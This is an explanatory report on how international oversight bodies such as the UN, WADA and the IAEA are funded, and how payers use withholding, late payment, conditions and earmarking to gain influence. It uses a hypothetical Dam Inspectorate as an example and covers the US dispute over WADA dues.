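# Who pays for international oversight bodies: donor leverage, enforcement and independent financing

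## How oversight bodies are paid and how payers gain influence

An international oversight body is an organisation that inspects, investigates, rates or certifies others against agreed rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear plants, the World Anti-Doping Agency checks whether countries test their athletes properly, and private auditors certify factories for the brands that buy from them. Few of these bodies can tax anyone, so most depend on money from governments, firms and foundations. Often a major funder is also subject to the body's scrutiny, which is called overlap of payer and target. Such a funder has an obvious reason to use donor leverage, the ability to change what a body does by giving, restricting or refusing money. Governments have begun to set up international bodies for artificial intelligence, which also need an income.

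### Sources of income

Members of an international organisation usually owe assessed contributions, or dues, under a formula the organisation sets. Governments, firms and foundations may also make voluntary contributions, which they can stop. Daugirdas (2021) points out in *Funding Global Governance* that hardly any formal rules govern voluntary money, although international organisations increasingly rely on it. Contributions are earmarked if the donor restricts them to a purpose it chooses, and are otherwise called core money. Some bodies also charge firms or people user fees for a service or for supervision. Others receive a levy, which is a compulsory charge on an activity or good, set as a rate on a measured base. A few have capital to invest.

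| Income | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | The members together, by formula | Any member, by breaking its obligation |
| Core voluntary contributions | Each donor | The donor, lawfully and at any time |
| Earmarked contributions | Each donor, along with the purpose | The donor; meanwhile the body cannot move the money to other work |
| User fees | The body, its members or a legislature | Whoever sets the tariff; the payer too, if it can go elsewhere |
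| Levies | A legislature or a treaty | Whoever can repeal the levy; a single payer only by evasion or by doing less of the activity |
| Investment income | Markets and the size of the capital | No outside payer, though a bad year can |

The United Nations system had an income of $68.3 billion in 2024, according to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, mostly from assessed and voluntary contributions. Voluntary contributions have long been the larger of the two. According to Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, earmarked voluntary contributions alone made up 61 per cent of a total of $60 billion in 2021.

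### How a scale of assessments works

A scale of assessments lists the percentage of an organisation's expenses that each member must pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the UN's rates for 2025 to 2027 according to capacity to pay. The calculation starts with each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years and normally converted at market exchange rates, and then deducts an allowance for debt. Countries whose income per head is below the average of all members get a further deduction equal to 80 per cent of the percentage gap, so a country at half the average has only 60 per cent of its income counted. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent and at most 22 per cent, or at most 0.01 per cent if it is a least developed country. Because the rates must add up to 100 per cent, the other members pay whatever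 a cap takes off one member's share.

The United States is at the ceiling of 22.000 per cent, followed by China at 20.004, Japan at 6.930 and Germany at 5.692. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027. Under that budget, the floor would be about $33,000 a year, China's share $660 million and the American share $726 million. Peacekeeping has a separate, steeper scale, on which the United Nations lists the United States at 26.16 per cent and China at 23.79 for 2025.

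According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2024), each country has one vote in the General Assembly, however much it pays, and on the rare occasions when the budget is put to a vote, it needs two thirds of the members present and voting. Adding up the rates in the scale shows that the 129 members with the smallest shares, enough for two thirds of all 193, together owe less than 2 per cent of the budget, and much of the large payers' resentment comes from this imbalance.

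### How money becomes pressure

A hypothetical Dam Inspectorate makes the methods easier to compare. It has 40 member states, inspects large dams and publishes safety ratings. It spends $40 million a year, all from dues, and one member, Norland, owes a quarter of them.

Withholding is deliberate non-payment to protest or win a concession. Norland's parliament might withhold the $10 million until the Inspectorate withdraws an "unsafe" rating for a Norland dam. The United States has withheld money from the World Anti-Doping Agency, and it holds back about $153.4 million from the UN in what it calls "policy-based withholdings". The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reports that $10.6 million of this was meant for the Human Rights Council.

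Late payment is a less visible way to apply pressure. Norland could pay in full every November, ten months after the due date, and leave the director to telephone its finance ministry each summer, just as the draft ratings go out. Late payment is normal at the UN, where only 55 members paid their 2026 regular dues within the 30 days allowed, according to Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026), and China transferred $641.4 million in September. The motive can't be inferred from the date of a payment, so it is hard to accuse a late payer of applying pressure. The penalty is also remote, because under Article 19 of the UN Charter a member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears (dues unpaid for whatever reason) exceed two years' worth.

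Norland might instead set a condition, paying only when the Inspectorate agrees to announce every visit 60 days ahead. In April 2026 the United States reportedly set nine conditions for releasing money it owed the UN. The Standard's *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* lists some of them, including a pension overhaul, less business-class travel, fewer senior posts and an end to Chinese payments into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. Guterres replied that assessed contributions are "non-negotiable" (Reuters, *UN’s Guterres says money owed by US is ‘non-negotiable’*, 2026). In August Washington announced what Amiri and Lee (2026), in *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, call its largest payment since it demanded sweeping reforms, and most of that money arrived in September. It is hard to say whether the conditions worked. The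 UN Secretariat has shed 3,116 posts, but it launched that reform programme well before April, when it was already under American pressure.

Donors can also gain influence without making threats, by earmarking money for particular work. If Norland offers an extra $5 million solely for inspecting dams in a rival country, the Inspectorate will assign its best engineers to that work. In practice, Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) reports that far-right governments give less to the UN refugee agency than other donors do, and that when they do give, they are much more likely to pay for sending migrants home, which is not one of the agency's primary aims. Donors also pay for extra scrutiny of the organisations they fund. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2025) found them asking for audits, evaluations and investigations beyond what the organisations provide as standard.

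States can also gain influence through budget committees, even if they pay little. Norland could persuade enough members to remove the funding for the satellite images that the Inspectorate uses to find undeclared dams. In humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Report on how governments work behind the scenes* (2025), the advocacy group ISHR accuses a small group of states led by China and Russia of using this tactic against the UN's human rights work.

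A zero-growth rule weakens an oversight body less visibly. If the members freeze the Inspectorate's budget at $40 million for ten years while prices rise 3 per cent a year, the final year's budget buys what about $30 million bought at the start. The Inspectorate can then pay for about a quarter less work, although no member has voted against an inspection.

Payers also gain influence when officials hold back because they expect a reaction. The Inspectorate's director leaves Norland's largest dam off next year's calendar because the Norland parliament is about to debate the country's dues. Nobody in Norland asked for this, and there may be no written record of it. A lack of recorded threats is therefore weak evidence of independence, since it could mean either that the payer has no influence or that officials understand its influence so well that it doesn't need to threaten them.

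### When leverage should be strong

Four conditions should make these methods bite:

- One payer has a large share of the income.
- Payment is discretionary, in law or because nothing much happens to a member that stops.
- No one can replace the money in time.
- The payer is also a target of the body's work.

The last condition gives a payer a motive to interfere and the others give it the means, so a body can be very exposed to a payer that has no reason to interfere. The UN meets the second condition only in practice, since dues are a treaty obligation. On the third, the UN's ceiling on a member's share makes American money hard to replace, because China could not take over the American share through the scale of assessments without going far above 22 per cent. China would have to give the money voluntarily, which would give it the leverage instead.

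If Norland stops paying the Dam Inspectorate, the other members still contribute $2.5 million a month. The inspectorate spends $3.33 million a month, which leaves a gap of $0.83 million. Its $10 million reserve, equal to three months' spending, can cover that gap for twelve months. In general, a reserve of *m* months' spending covers the loss of a payer with share *s* of the budget for *m*/*s* months, here 3/0.25 = 12.

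The one-year estimate assumes that everyone else pays in even instalments. If the others have paid only a third of their $30 million by the end of June, the Inspectorate has received $10 million and spent $20 million, and the reserve is empty after six months. Some costs are also hard to cut quickly. If salaries, rent and pensions take $30 million and inspection trips take the other $10 million, Norland's missing quarter equals the whole inspection budget. A director who cannot dismiss staff quickly will cancel trips first, so the Inspectorate will keep its staff and offices but stop visiting dams.

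Accounting rules can add to the damage. According to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026), the UN long had to return unspent budget money to its members, even money it had never received, until the General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026. Under the old rule, an Inspectorate that cancelled $5 million of trips because Norland had not paid would owe its members a $5 million credit the following year.

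The UN's reserve is much smaller than the one in the invented example. For 2025 the United Nations set its Working Capital Fund, which members advance according to the scale of assessments, at $250 million. That is less than one month of a $3.3 billion budget, or about four months of the American share. Organisations that lose money tend to respond as the example predicts, starting with posts. *Mapping of Multilateral Organisations' Response to the Current Funding Environment*, a survey by MOPAN, a network of donor governments that assesses such organisations, found that 13 of 18 respondents had abolished posts or frozen hiring and nine had laid off staff. Sixteen were also looking for new money, which can create new dependence.

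### What research finds about funding and autonomy

The political scientist Erin Graham has done the most to explain how the UN came to depend on money it does not control. Graham (2015) argues in *Money and multilateralism* that funding rules are themselves a form of government. Members decide together what the money is for under mandatory rules, but each donor decides alone under restricted voluntary rules, which results in what she calls an "increasingly bilateral United Nations".

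The UN's early technical assistance programmes ran on voluntary money but prohibited donors from earmarking it. Graham's *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations* traces how this changed through a long case study of the UN's economic development institutions. In the 1960s the UN relaxed the prohibition because supportive states such as the Netherlands and Sweden, which wanted it to do more, were offering extra contributions for particular purposes. Some forty years later, earmarked contributions dominated, and donors were using the same rules to constrain the organisation. Members agreed in 2018 to shift back towards core money, but the core share of voluntary funding has fallen since.

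Graham's evidence is historical and concerns who allocates the money. Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, studied staffing, using financial and personnel data from 15 UN agencies over time. They found that more voluntary money was associated with more employees. But the larger the share of an agency's income that came from voluntary money, the smaller its share of permanent staff became in the following years. This matters for inspectors because an official on a short contract has more to lose from annoying a funder. The study measured only contracts, however, so it is an inference that short contracts make officials more timid.

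The largest statistical test is in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023). It compared the performance of earmarked and core-funded projects among 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. The regressions held country, sector and year constant. Because donors might earmark money for pet projects that would have gone badly anyway, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which should predict earmarking and affect project quality only through it. Their instrument was the share of earmarked projects within the same type of World Bank loan in the same year.

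Earmarked World Bank projects scored 0.06 points lower on a six-point scale of how well the Bank did its job, and they cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise. The authors attribute this to the extra reporting that donors demand. The effect on quality is small and was statistically significant at only two of the five organisations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. It disappeared when the authors looked at whether projects achieved their objectives. The cost result seems more reliable. Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* cites a similar pattern across whole organisations, where a rise of 30 percentage points in the earmarked share is associated with weaker internal procedures.

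The research supports the claim that voluntary and earmarked money shifts control towards individual donors, makes staff jobs less secure and adds paperwork. None of these studies measures whether a body is more lenient towards states that fund it, and a development bank's project ratings are a poor proxy for such leniency.

### The case for control by payers

Many people who study or fund international organisations see nothing improper in donor leverage. Officials far from any electorate may waste money or pursue their own aims, a problem that principal–agent theorists call slack, and the budget is one of the few tools member states have against it. Legislatures must also answer to taxpayers for what they spend abroad. At the UN, a large payer that loses every budget vote has little leverage other than its payment. Some evidence suggests that the pressure helps. An older United Nations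 review of how its organisations raise money found that critical studies by major donors had served as "wake-up calls" and pushed many organisations to improve their procedures.

Heinzel and colleagues partly answer the accountability argument by arguing that the drawbacks of some of this control outweigh its benefits. A more basic objection is that the argument treats the payer as an owner checking on a contractor, but an oversight body may also be inspecting the payer. Norland is acting as an owner if it asks why the Inspectorate's engineers fly business class, but it is judging its own case if it makes payment depend on the rating of its own dam. It has no right to do that, however much its taxpayers contribute.

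Most real demands are harder to classify. A payer that wants to cut "ineffective" inspections might be trying to save money or to avoid scrutiny, and it will always say it is saving money. A partial test is who decides on the cut. A saving that all members adopt through the governing body has a better claim to count as accountability than one that a single debtor sets as a condition for paying what it already owes. The American list of April 2026 fails this test as a whole, although any careful member might ask about several of its items, such as air fares.

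## The World Anti-Doping Agency and withheld American dues

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) keeps the World Anti-Doping Code, the common rules on drugs in sport, and judges whether national anti-doping agencies follow it. It is a Swiss foundation with its headquarters in Montreal. The United States used to be its largest government funder but has not paid its dues for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The American complaint is that WADA went easy on athletes from another country. That makes this case more plausibly about accountability than most cases of withholding, which raise the worry that a government is trying to escape scrutiny.

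### One unpaid dollar can cost two

Governments pay half of WADA's budget, and the Olympic Movement, meaning the International Olympic Committee (IOC) and the sports bodies around it, matches their contributions. Governments, rather than WADA, set each country's dues. In a letter answering earlier American criticism, WADA (2020) reminded the U.S. government that it had taken part in setting them. The dues loosely follow the size of each country's athletic team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WADA to weigh barring Trump, U.S. officials from L.A. Olympics*. For 2026, Benin and Botswana each owed $1,365, as Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) reports, while the United States owed nearly $4 million.

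WADA's board adopted two budgets for 2025, one of $57.5 million with Russia's dues and one of $54.7 million without them, according to The Sports Examiner's *World Anti-Doping Agency WADA Foundation Board adopts budgets*. Russia owed only $1.4 million, but the Olympic Movement would have matched that payment, so WADA stood to lose $2.8 million.

Matching therefore gives a large payer more leverage than its payment suggests. A government that owes 10 per cent of the governments' half pays 5 per cent of the whole budget. If it stops paying, WADA can also lose the matching 5 per cent, for a total loss of 10 per cent. In a 2020 statement of the American case, the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) put the US share at more than 14.5 per cent of government money. The United States could put 14.5 per cent of WADA's budget at risk by withholding about 7 per cent, and any reserve covering the gap would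 last half as long as if only the US payment were lost.

A Mile A Minute takes the unpaid American sums below from WADA. The last column doubles them.

| Dues for | President | Unpaid | Possible loss with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden | $3,624,983 | $7,249,966 |
| 2025 | Trump | $3,842,482 | $7,684,964 |
| 2026 | Trump | $3,957,756 | $7,915,512 |
| Total | | $11,425,221 | $22,850,442 |

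WADA's loss is at most $22.9 million and probably smaller. The agency told AFP in February 2026 that extra money from other public authorities had "substantially mitigated" the damage. If the Olympic Movement matches the total that governments pay, each extra dollar from a government restores two dollars of WADA's income.

Matching also means that the IOC doesn't cover what governments fail to pay. If it did, it would pay more than half the cost of policing its own Games. Even at half, much of the funding comes from those being overseen, since the IOC and the sports federations run the events at which athletes get caught, and a scandal damages what they sell. The Los Angeles Times mentions an IOC push to stop a potential FBI investigation into the Chinese case, which angered many American swimmers. No IOC threat to cut its half has surfaced in the dispute, but the IOC has so many seats on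 the board that it has little need to threaten cuts.

### How the dispute unfolded

American distrust of WADA dates from its handling of the Russian doping scandal around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. In 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, the United States threatened to stop paying its dues. WADA complained in a letter that American representatives had sat on its board for 21 years without raising the allegations they were now making.

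In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping regulator concluded that contaminated food from a hotel kitchen was to blame. WADA accepted this, so the swimmers were not penalized and could compete at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the case only in 2024, the year some of the same swimmers competed in Paris. A review cleared WADA's conduct, according to *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*, an AFP report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. AFP calls the review independent, but WADA had commissioned it, and it did not satisfy Washington.

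The Biden administration let the 31 December 2024 deadline pass without paying its 2024 dues, WADA confirmed to Front Office Sports (*U.S. Government Didn't Pay 2024 Dues to World Anti-Doping Agency*). The White House said it had lost faith in WADA's ability to guard against banned drugs, AZERTAC reported. The Trump administration withheld the 2025 dues as well.

Congress then wrote a condition into an appropriations law, which Trump signed on 3 February 2026. Steptoe's *US tensions with WADA continue against an Olympic backdrop* explains that WADA gets nothing until outside anti-doping experts and auditors show that its Executive Committee and Foundation "are operating consistent with their duties". The law sets aside $3.7 million, according to the Associated Press. That is less than a third of the debt, so a positive audit alone would still leave about $7.7 million unpaid.

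WADA's president, Witold Bańka, rejected the demand two days later at the Winter Olympics in Milan. He listed the audits WADA already undergoes and said that "the contribution is not conditional". Sara Carter, who directs the White House drug-policy office, replied that the United States would not be "bullied or manipulated into paying".

### What happened to WADA's budget

WADA's 2027 budget projects operating income of $56.3 million, according to its own announcement, as relayed by Carveth (2026) in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*. Karl Stoss, who chairs the finance committee, gave the board the same figure on 26 November 2026, according to Sportal.bg's *Ще борят допинга с над 50 млн. долара догодина*. Some press reports incorrectly put the budget at $58.3 million. WADA plans to spend $53.4 million on operations and put about $500,000 into its reserves.

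The 8.5 per cent rise that both accounts give for 2027 is measured against the latest forecast for 2026, which works out at about $51.9 million. In December 2025, WADA had expected $54.5 million for 2026, as Симоненко (2025) reported for the Russian state agency RIA Novosti in *Бюджет WADA в 2026 году составит 54,5 миллиона долларов*. That plan included Russia's dues but not the American ones, according to Sportal.bg's *Световната антидопингова агенция не е получила вноските от Русия и САЩ*. WADA billed Russia about $1.44 million for 2026, so losing that money and the matching funds would account for the whole drop of $2.6 million. This is inferred from the totals, and WADA may have lost or gained money elsewhere. The 2027 budget is still below the fuller of the two versions for 2025, even before adjusting for inflation.

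WADA reported a deficit of $3.1 million for 2024. In 2025 it travelled less, moved meetings online, paused some activities and left posts vacant. It planned to cut operating costs by another $1 million in 2026. Stuart Kemp, its chief operating officer, told the board in November that WADA had also cut research grants planned for 2026, as M24's *WADA выразило обеспокоенность из-за неуплаты взносов Россией и США* reports. He also said that its risk and audit committee now considered finances the biggest risk. In February, Bańka had called WADA "financially very stable". The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but Bańka was telling a debtor that WADA could manage without it, while Kemp was explaining to the other payers why they should worry.

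Most of the increase for 2027 comes from additional government money and a 3 per cent annual rise in everyone's dues. Kazakhstan is one government that has given extra money, in its case for anti-doping research, according to the Olympic Council of Asia's *WADA thanks Kazakhstan for additional support* (2026). Kazpravda's *Ключевые решения WADA* notes that a Kazakh laboratory is going through WADA accreditation. Nothing suggests that the gift will affect the accreditation, but it shows how replacing one payer can lead WADA to take money from another government it oversees, though on a smaller scale.

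### Penalties for governments that do not pay

WADA's statutes already bar representatives of a country that has not paid its dues from the Foundation Board, which takes the final decisions, and from the smaller Executive Committee. WADA applied this penalty to the United States in January 2025, days after the payment deadline. A UN member, by contrast, keeps its vote until it owes more than two years' dues. WADA's penalty does not affect athletes. Tygart, in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*, supported the withholding and stressed that Americans could still compete everywhere.

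In 2024, American officials successfully lobbied against a proposal for tougher penalties on governments that withhold dues. When the proposal came back in March 2026, the United States had lost its seats and no longer had a vote on the committee.

The idea of penalising governments that withhold funds goes back to the 2020 dispute. According to Front Office Sports' *U.S. Move to Pull WADA Funding Could Threaten Athlete Participation*, a WADA spokesperson said at the time that several governments were "shocked" that a country could withdraw funding without consequences and had asked for a rule change. A WADA working group later drew up penalties. According to Fox Mandal's *WADA Proposes Additions to the Anti-Doping Code on Governments Withholding Funds*, WADA could limit a country's right to bid for major events, keep its officials away from such events, and restrict their membership of the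 boards of sports bodies that have signed the Code.

The Associated Press obtained the draft that went to the Executive Committee in March 2026. It set out three tiers of sanctions for any government that had not paid its dues by 31 January of the year after it was billed. The harshest tier included barring government representatives from world championships and from the Olympic and Paralympic Games, which could have kept the American president out of the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles.

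WADA called the report "entirely misleading", saying the rule would not apply retroactively and so would not cover the Los Angeles Games. But according to the Los Angeles Times, the draft did not mention retroactivity. The draft's dates also make WADA's answer puzzling. If WADA adopted the rule in 2026 or 2027, an American bill for 2027 still unpaid on 31 January 2028 would trigger sanctions months before the Games, even if the rule were not retroactive. WADA may have meant to exempt events whose hosts had already been chosen, but its spokesman did not explain what "retroactively" meant when the Associated Press asked.

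Sanctioning governments also posed a legal problem, because the Code's signatories are sports bodies and anti-doping agencies, not governments. The Canadian anti-doping body CCES (2024) objected for this reason to putting such sanctions in the Code, and suggested using the UNESCO convention against doping, which does bind states. In September 2025, a Council of Europe committee discussed a legal opinion on whether WADA could impose such sanctions on states (Council of Europe, *List of decisions*, 2025). Enforcing them would be even harder, and Rahul Gupta, who had led the American opposition in 2024, asked whether WADA planned to get a red notice from Interpol.

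Swimming World's *World Anti-Doping Agency Tables Funds Withholding Discussion, Area of Conflict with U.S* reports that the Executive Committee referred the proposal for further discussion instead of adopting it. WADA said it would return to the matter later in the year, but no decision was reported from the board's November meeting. On 30 November, Carveth still described the rule as one the committee had put off in March. For now, losing board seats remains the only penalty.

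### Whether enforcement changed

There is no sign that withholding dues changed how WADA treated the Chinese swimmers. WADA has stood by its decision and has not agreed to the external audit. It hired an internal auditor in 2025, after the first missed payment, and now cites this as evidence of good governance. American pressure may have contributed to the hire, but WADA had set up its risk and audit committee in 2022, before the swimmers' case became public, so it may already have been moving toward stronger internal oversight.

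Russia offers another test, because it has been both a payer and the target of WADA's toughest measures. It paid between $700,000 and $900,000 a year from 2016 to 2019 and more than $1 million in each of the next three years, according to Athletics Illustrated's *WADA and USADA at it again*. These payments did not secure a compliant rating. Russia's anti-doping agency was still non-compliant in November 2026, when Bańka said that trust in it was "very limited" (Cyprus Mail, *Trust in Russian anti-doping system remains 'very limited', WADA chief says*, 2026). The recent evidence is weaker, though, because WADA cannot lift the rating without an audit in Moscow, which it considers too dangerous while drones are landing there. Russia also blames sanctions and banks for its missing payments, so a more favorable rating might not have brought in any money.

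The cuts could have weakened enforcement even if nobody at WADA changed a decision. As far as the published figures show, they fell mainly on research, travel and vacant posts. Part of the extra money for 2027 is for intelligence and investigations. Less research may still lead WADA to catch fewer cheats in a few years, since laboratories cannot detect a drug until someone has developed a test for it.

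The clearest recent clash was over rules on testing at major events. The host country's anti-doping agency has an obvious conflict of interest if it decides which athletes to test. In June 2026, a WADA working group recommended that an independent body take over test planning, athlete selection, some sample collection and the handling of results, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). WADA's vice-president, Yang Yang, said that the Olympics already worked this way and that the group wanted to make the model mandatory at other major events. The consultation draft, described in Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026), covered the Olympics, the Paralympics and senior world championships in Olympic sports.

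The United States opposed the change. The 2028 Games in Los Angeles will be the first Olympics under the new rules, which will restrict USADA as the host country's agency. On 4 September, Carter wrote to the IOC's president, Kirsty Coventry, asking that the IOC's representatives on the Executive Committee vote against the rules. She argued that they would raise costs and complicate the organisers' work. The committee approved them unanimously six days later, according to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. From 2027, the host country's agency may not plan the tests or choose which athletes to test at the Olympic and Paralympic Games, and its staff may not test their own country's athletes unless there is no practical alternative.

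The vote is only limited evidence that WADA can withstand pressure from a donor. No one on the committee voted against, even though the United States, WADA's biggest government funder and the host of the IOC's next Summer Games, had objected through Carter's letter. But the United States had already stopped paying and had no vote, so it had little left to threaten. The vote doesn't show what WADA would have done if the United States had been a paying member with a seat.

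The final rules were also milder than the June proposal. The committee made independent planning binding at the Olympics, which already used it, but sports federations will apply the rules to other major events only "when they consider it appropriate". WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, attributed the changes to concerns about cost and logistics raised during the consultation. Carter had made the same arguments, but other organisers also had good reason to make them, so it would be a stretch to credit the changes to American money.

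### Accountability or conditional dues

The American case for withholding dues is serious. WADA accepted a national regulator's account of 23 positive tests on its own country's team, and the public learned of this only three years later. American officials suspect that China has too much influence over WADA. According to USADA's 2020 statement, the United States also had less than 5.3 per cent of the governments' representation on the board, far below its share of their payments, so it could not expect to win disputes there by voting. Democrats and Republicans have backed the withholding almost unanimously, so it is hard to dismiss as one president's quarrel. An audit is also a modest request compared with a demand to change a doping verdict.

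WADA answers that when it was founded, all governments agreed to pay dues without conditions. "If every government attached conditions to its WADA dues, it would lead to chaos," it told AFP. This is a good argument whatever one thinks of the Chinese case. If Congress can demand an audit, Moscow can demand a better rating and Beijing can demand that WADA leave its swimmers alone, and each would present its condition as accountability. The matching rule increases the danger, because WADA can also lose a matching dollar for every dollar withheld. johansen.se's *The US has exposed the World Anti-Doping Agency’s precarious funding model* (2025) warns that the whole model could collapse if other countries copied the United States.

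WADA has a stronger case against conditions than against the audit itself. Against the audit, it cites its internal auditor, PwC's annual audits of its accounts, and an accreditation of its compliance monitoring. None of these gives an outside judgment on whether WADA's leaders handled the swimmers' case properly, which is what Congress wants to know. WADA chose the person who reviewed that case.

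The American law has a flaw of its own. Read literally, it releases the dues only if an audit shows that WADA's leaders are doing their duty, so completing an audit is not enough. An honest audit that found serious failings would leave WADA without the dues when it might need money to fix them. The condition also gives WADA a reason to want a flattering audit.

Most of this disagreement would disappear if WADA's own board ordered the audit and chose the auditors with the consent of governments on both sides. WADA could then accept outside scrutiny without conceding that a single funder may set terms. The two sides were at least exchanging letters in the weeks before the November meeting, and Niggli asked other governments to help bring the United States back.

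## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

The two best-known weapons inspectorates ran short of American money in 2026 without any public demand like the one Congress made of WADA, when it withheld dues over a particular case and named the audit that would release them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which many proposals for an international AI agency take as their model, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. Both depend mainly on dues their members owe under a treaty.

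### How members pay for nuclear inspections

The IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024) proposed a regular budget of €442.1 million, which members pay according to a scale modelled on the UN's. Of the €435.8 million for operating costs, 39 per cent (€171.4 million) goes to safeguards. These are the inspections, measurements, cameras and seals the agency uses to check states' declarations about their nuclear material. Inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year, according to an opinion piece in The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

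Salaries and other staff costs make up 74 per cent of the operating budget, and travel makes up 4 per cent, or €17.5 million. A late payment from a large member therefore threatens travel first, as in the invented example of the Dam Inspectorate.

The safeguards share of the IAEA budget barely changes. It was 38 per cent in 2014 and 39 per cent in 2023, according to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*. Every two years, members argue over how to balance inspections and safety against the promotion of nuclear technology. Promotion matters more to many developing countries, so a government that wants more inspections usually has to offer more technical cooperation in return. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, calls this linkage "stultifying". It also gives countries that pay very little a say over how much inspecting the agency can do.

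Poorer members long paid a reduced share of the safeguards budget, and the other members made up the difference. Richer and poorer members agreed to this arrangement, called shielding, in 1971, when the new Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to bring many developing countries under inspection. For example, if states that would normally owe 10 per cent of the safeguards budget pay only half that amount, the others must cover 95 per cent instead of 90, so each pays about 5.6 per cent more.

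In 2006 the members began to phase out shielding, over seven years for the richest shielded countries and over 25 for the least developed. Findlay complained in 2016 that China benefited greatly from safeguards but was still not paying its fair share. His complaint is probably out of date, because under the agreed timetable all but the least developed countries should have lost the discount by 2023.

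Arms Control Today recounts that wealthy members imposed zero real growth on the IAEA in the mid-1980s and that modest increases followed from 2003. Zero real growth means that the budget rises only with inflation, but in 2023 it rose by less. Mayhew and Kirsten report that the agency needed 11.6 per cent more than in 2022 to keep up with inflation and got 6.6 per cent. On a 2022 budget of €390.2 million, the difference is about €19.5 million. The operating budget for 2025 only just reached the sum the agency had wanted two years earlier.

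Voluntary money fills some of the gap. For 2025 the IAEA listed €160.8 million of operating work that the regular budget did not cover, roughly twice the amount in 2018. Inspections must be funded from the regular budget, which prevents donors from buying extra safeguards inspections of a rival, as Norland tried to do with dams. But donors may pay for research and training, and they usually earmark what they give. Findlay accepts that this help fills gaps but says it distorts the agency's planning.

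### What it cost to monitor the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA had to check that Iran complied. Inspectors needed daily access to the enrichment plants and had to monitor the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

That August, the agency's director general told its board that the work would cost €9.2 million a year. About €3.0 million was for the wider access Iran had granted under an additional protocol to its safeguards agreement, and €6.2 million was for checking the limits set by the deal itself. The work in Iran added about 7 per cent to the agency's 2016 safeguards budget of €135 million.

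Governments, including the United States, first covered the cost with voluntary contributions. From 2017 the members moved somewhat more than half of it into the regular budget, leaving around €4 million a year dependent on donors. The United States paid roughly a quarter of the regular budget, so it contributed about €1.3 million of the roughly €5 million that came from dues.

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and said that Iran was cheating. His government still owed its IAEA dues and could not lawfully subtract the €1.3 million, because each member pays a share of the whole budget. The IAEA kept reporting that Iran was within the limits, contradicting its largest payer, until mid-2019, when it reported that Iran had begun to exceed them. This is good evidence that the United States did not get the finding it wanted. But the United States kept paying, so the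 agency never had to choose between its finding and its income.

American help outside the budget was easier to stop. In late January 2025, Trump's freeze on foreign aid suspended two programmes through which American nuclear laboratories recruited, trained and equipped IAEA inspectors, according to the Bengali news site Bong Shomoy. Washington later restored one of them. The order was a general pause on aid, and there is no sign that it was meant to punish the inspectors, but a donor can harm an inspectorate without intending to.

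IAEA inspectors are now kept out of most Iranian nuclear sites for reasons other than money. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The agency cannot verify what has happened to 972 pounds of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. Iran says talks on inspections cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $672 million to remove and destroy Iran's nuclear material and to support inspections, according to a Fox News report relayed by Mail.ru. That sum would have paid for more than 50 years of monitoring under the 2015 deal, although most of it may be for removal and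 destruction, which cost far more than monitoring.

### Late dues since 2023

Members owed the IAEA €95.1 million at the end of 2021. In September 2023 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Japan Times and based on draft documents, a shortfall of about €220 million in that year's €650 million budget. The United States and China, the biggest contributors, also owed the most. Their annual contributions totalled €137 million, so the shortfall must have included older debts or money that other members owed. The director general, Rafael Grossi, later wrote that cash problems had become "far more acute than ever before" and had made it hard to plan.

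Bloomberg linked the late payments to the rivalry between the two countries, including their disputes over Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima plant and Australia's plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines. It said that countries traditionally use their funding of the agency to influence its decisions. They may well try to, but the 2023 delays are weak evidence of it, because the two governments wanted opposite things and were late at the same time. The agency has also continued to find that the Fukushima discharges are well below the limits, contrary to what China wanted. The American delay also has a more routine explanation, since the United States has for decades paid many international dues out of the budget year that begins in October, nine months after they fall due.

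The agency's finances were no better by 2026. Grossi warned in June that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. According to The Korea Times, the United States and China owe 45 per cent of the annual budget, roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly failed to pay on time.

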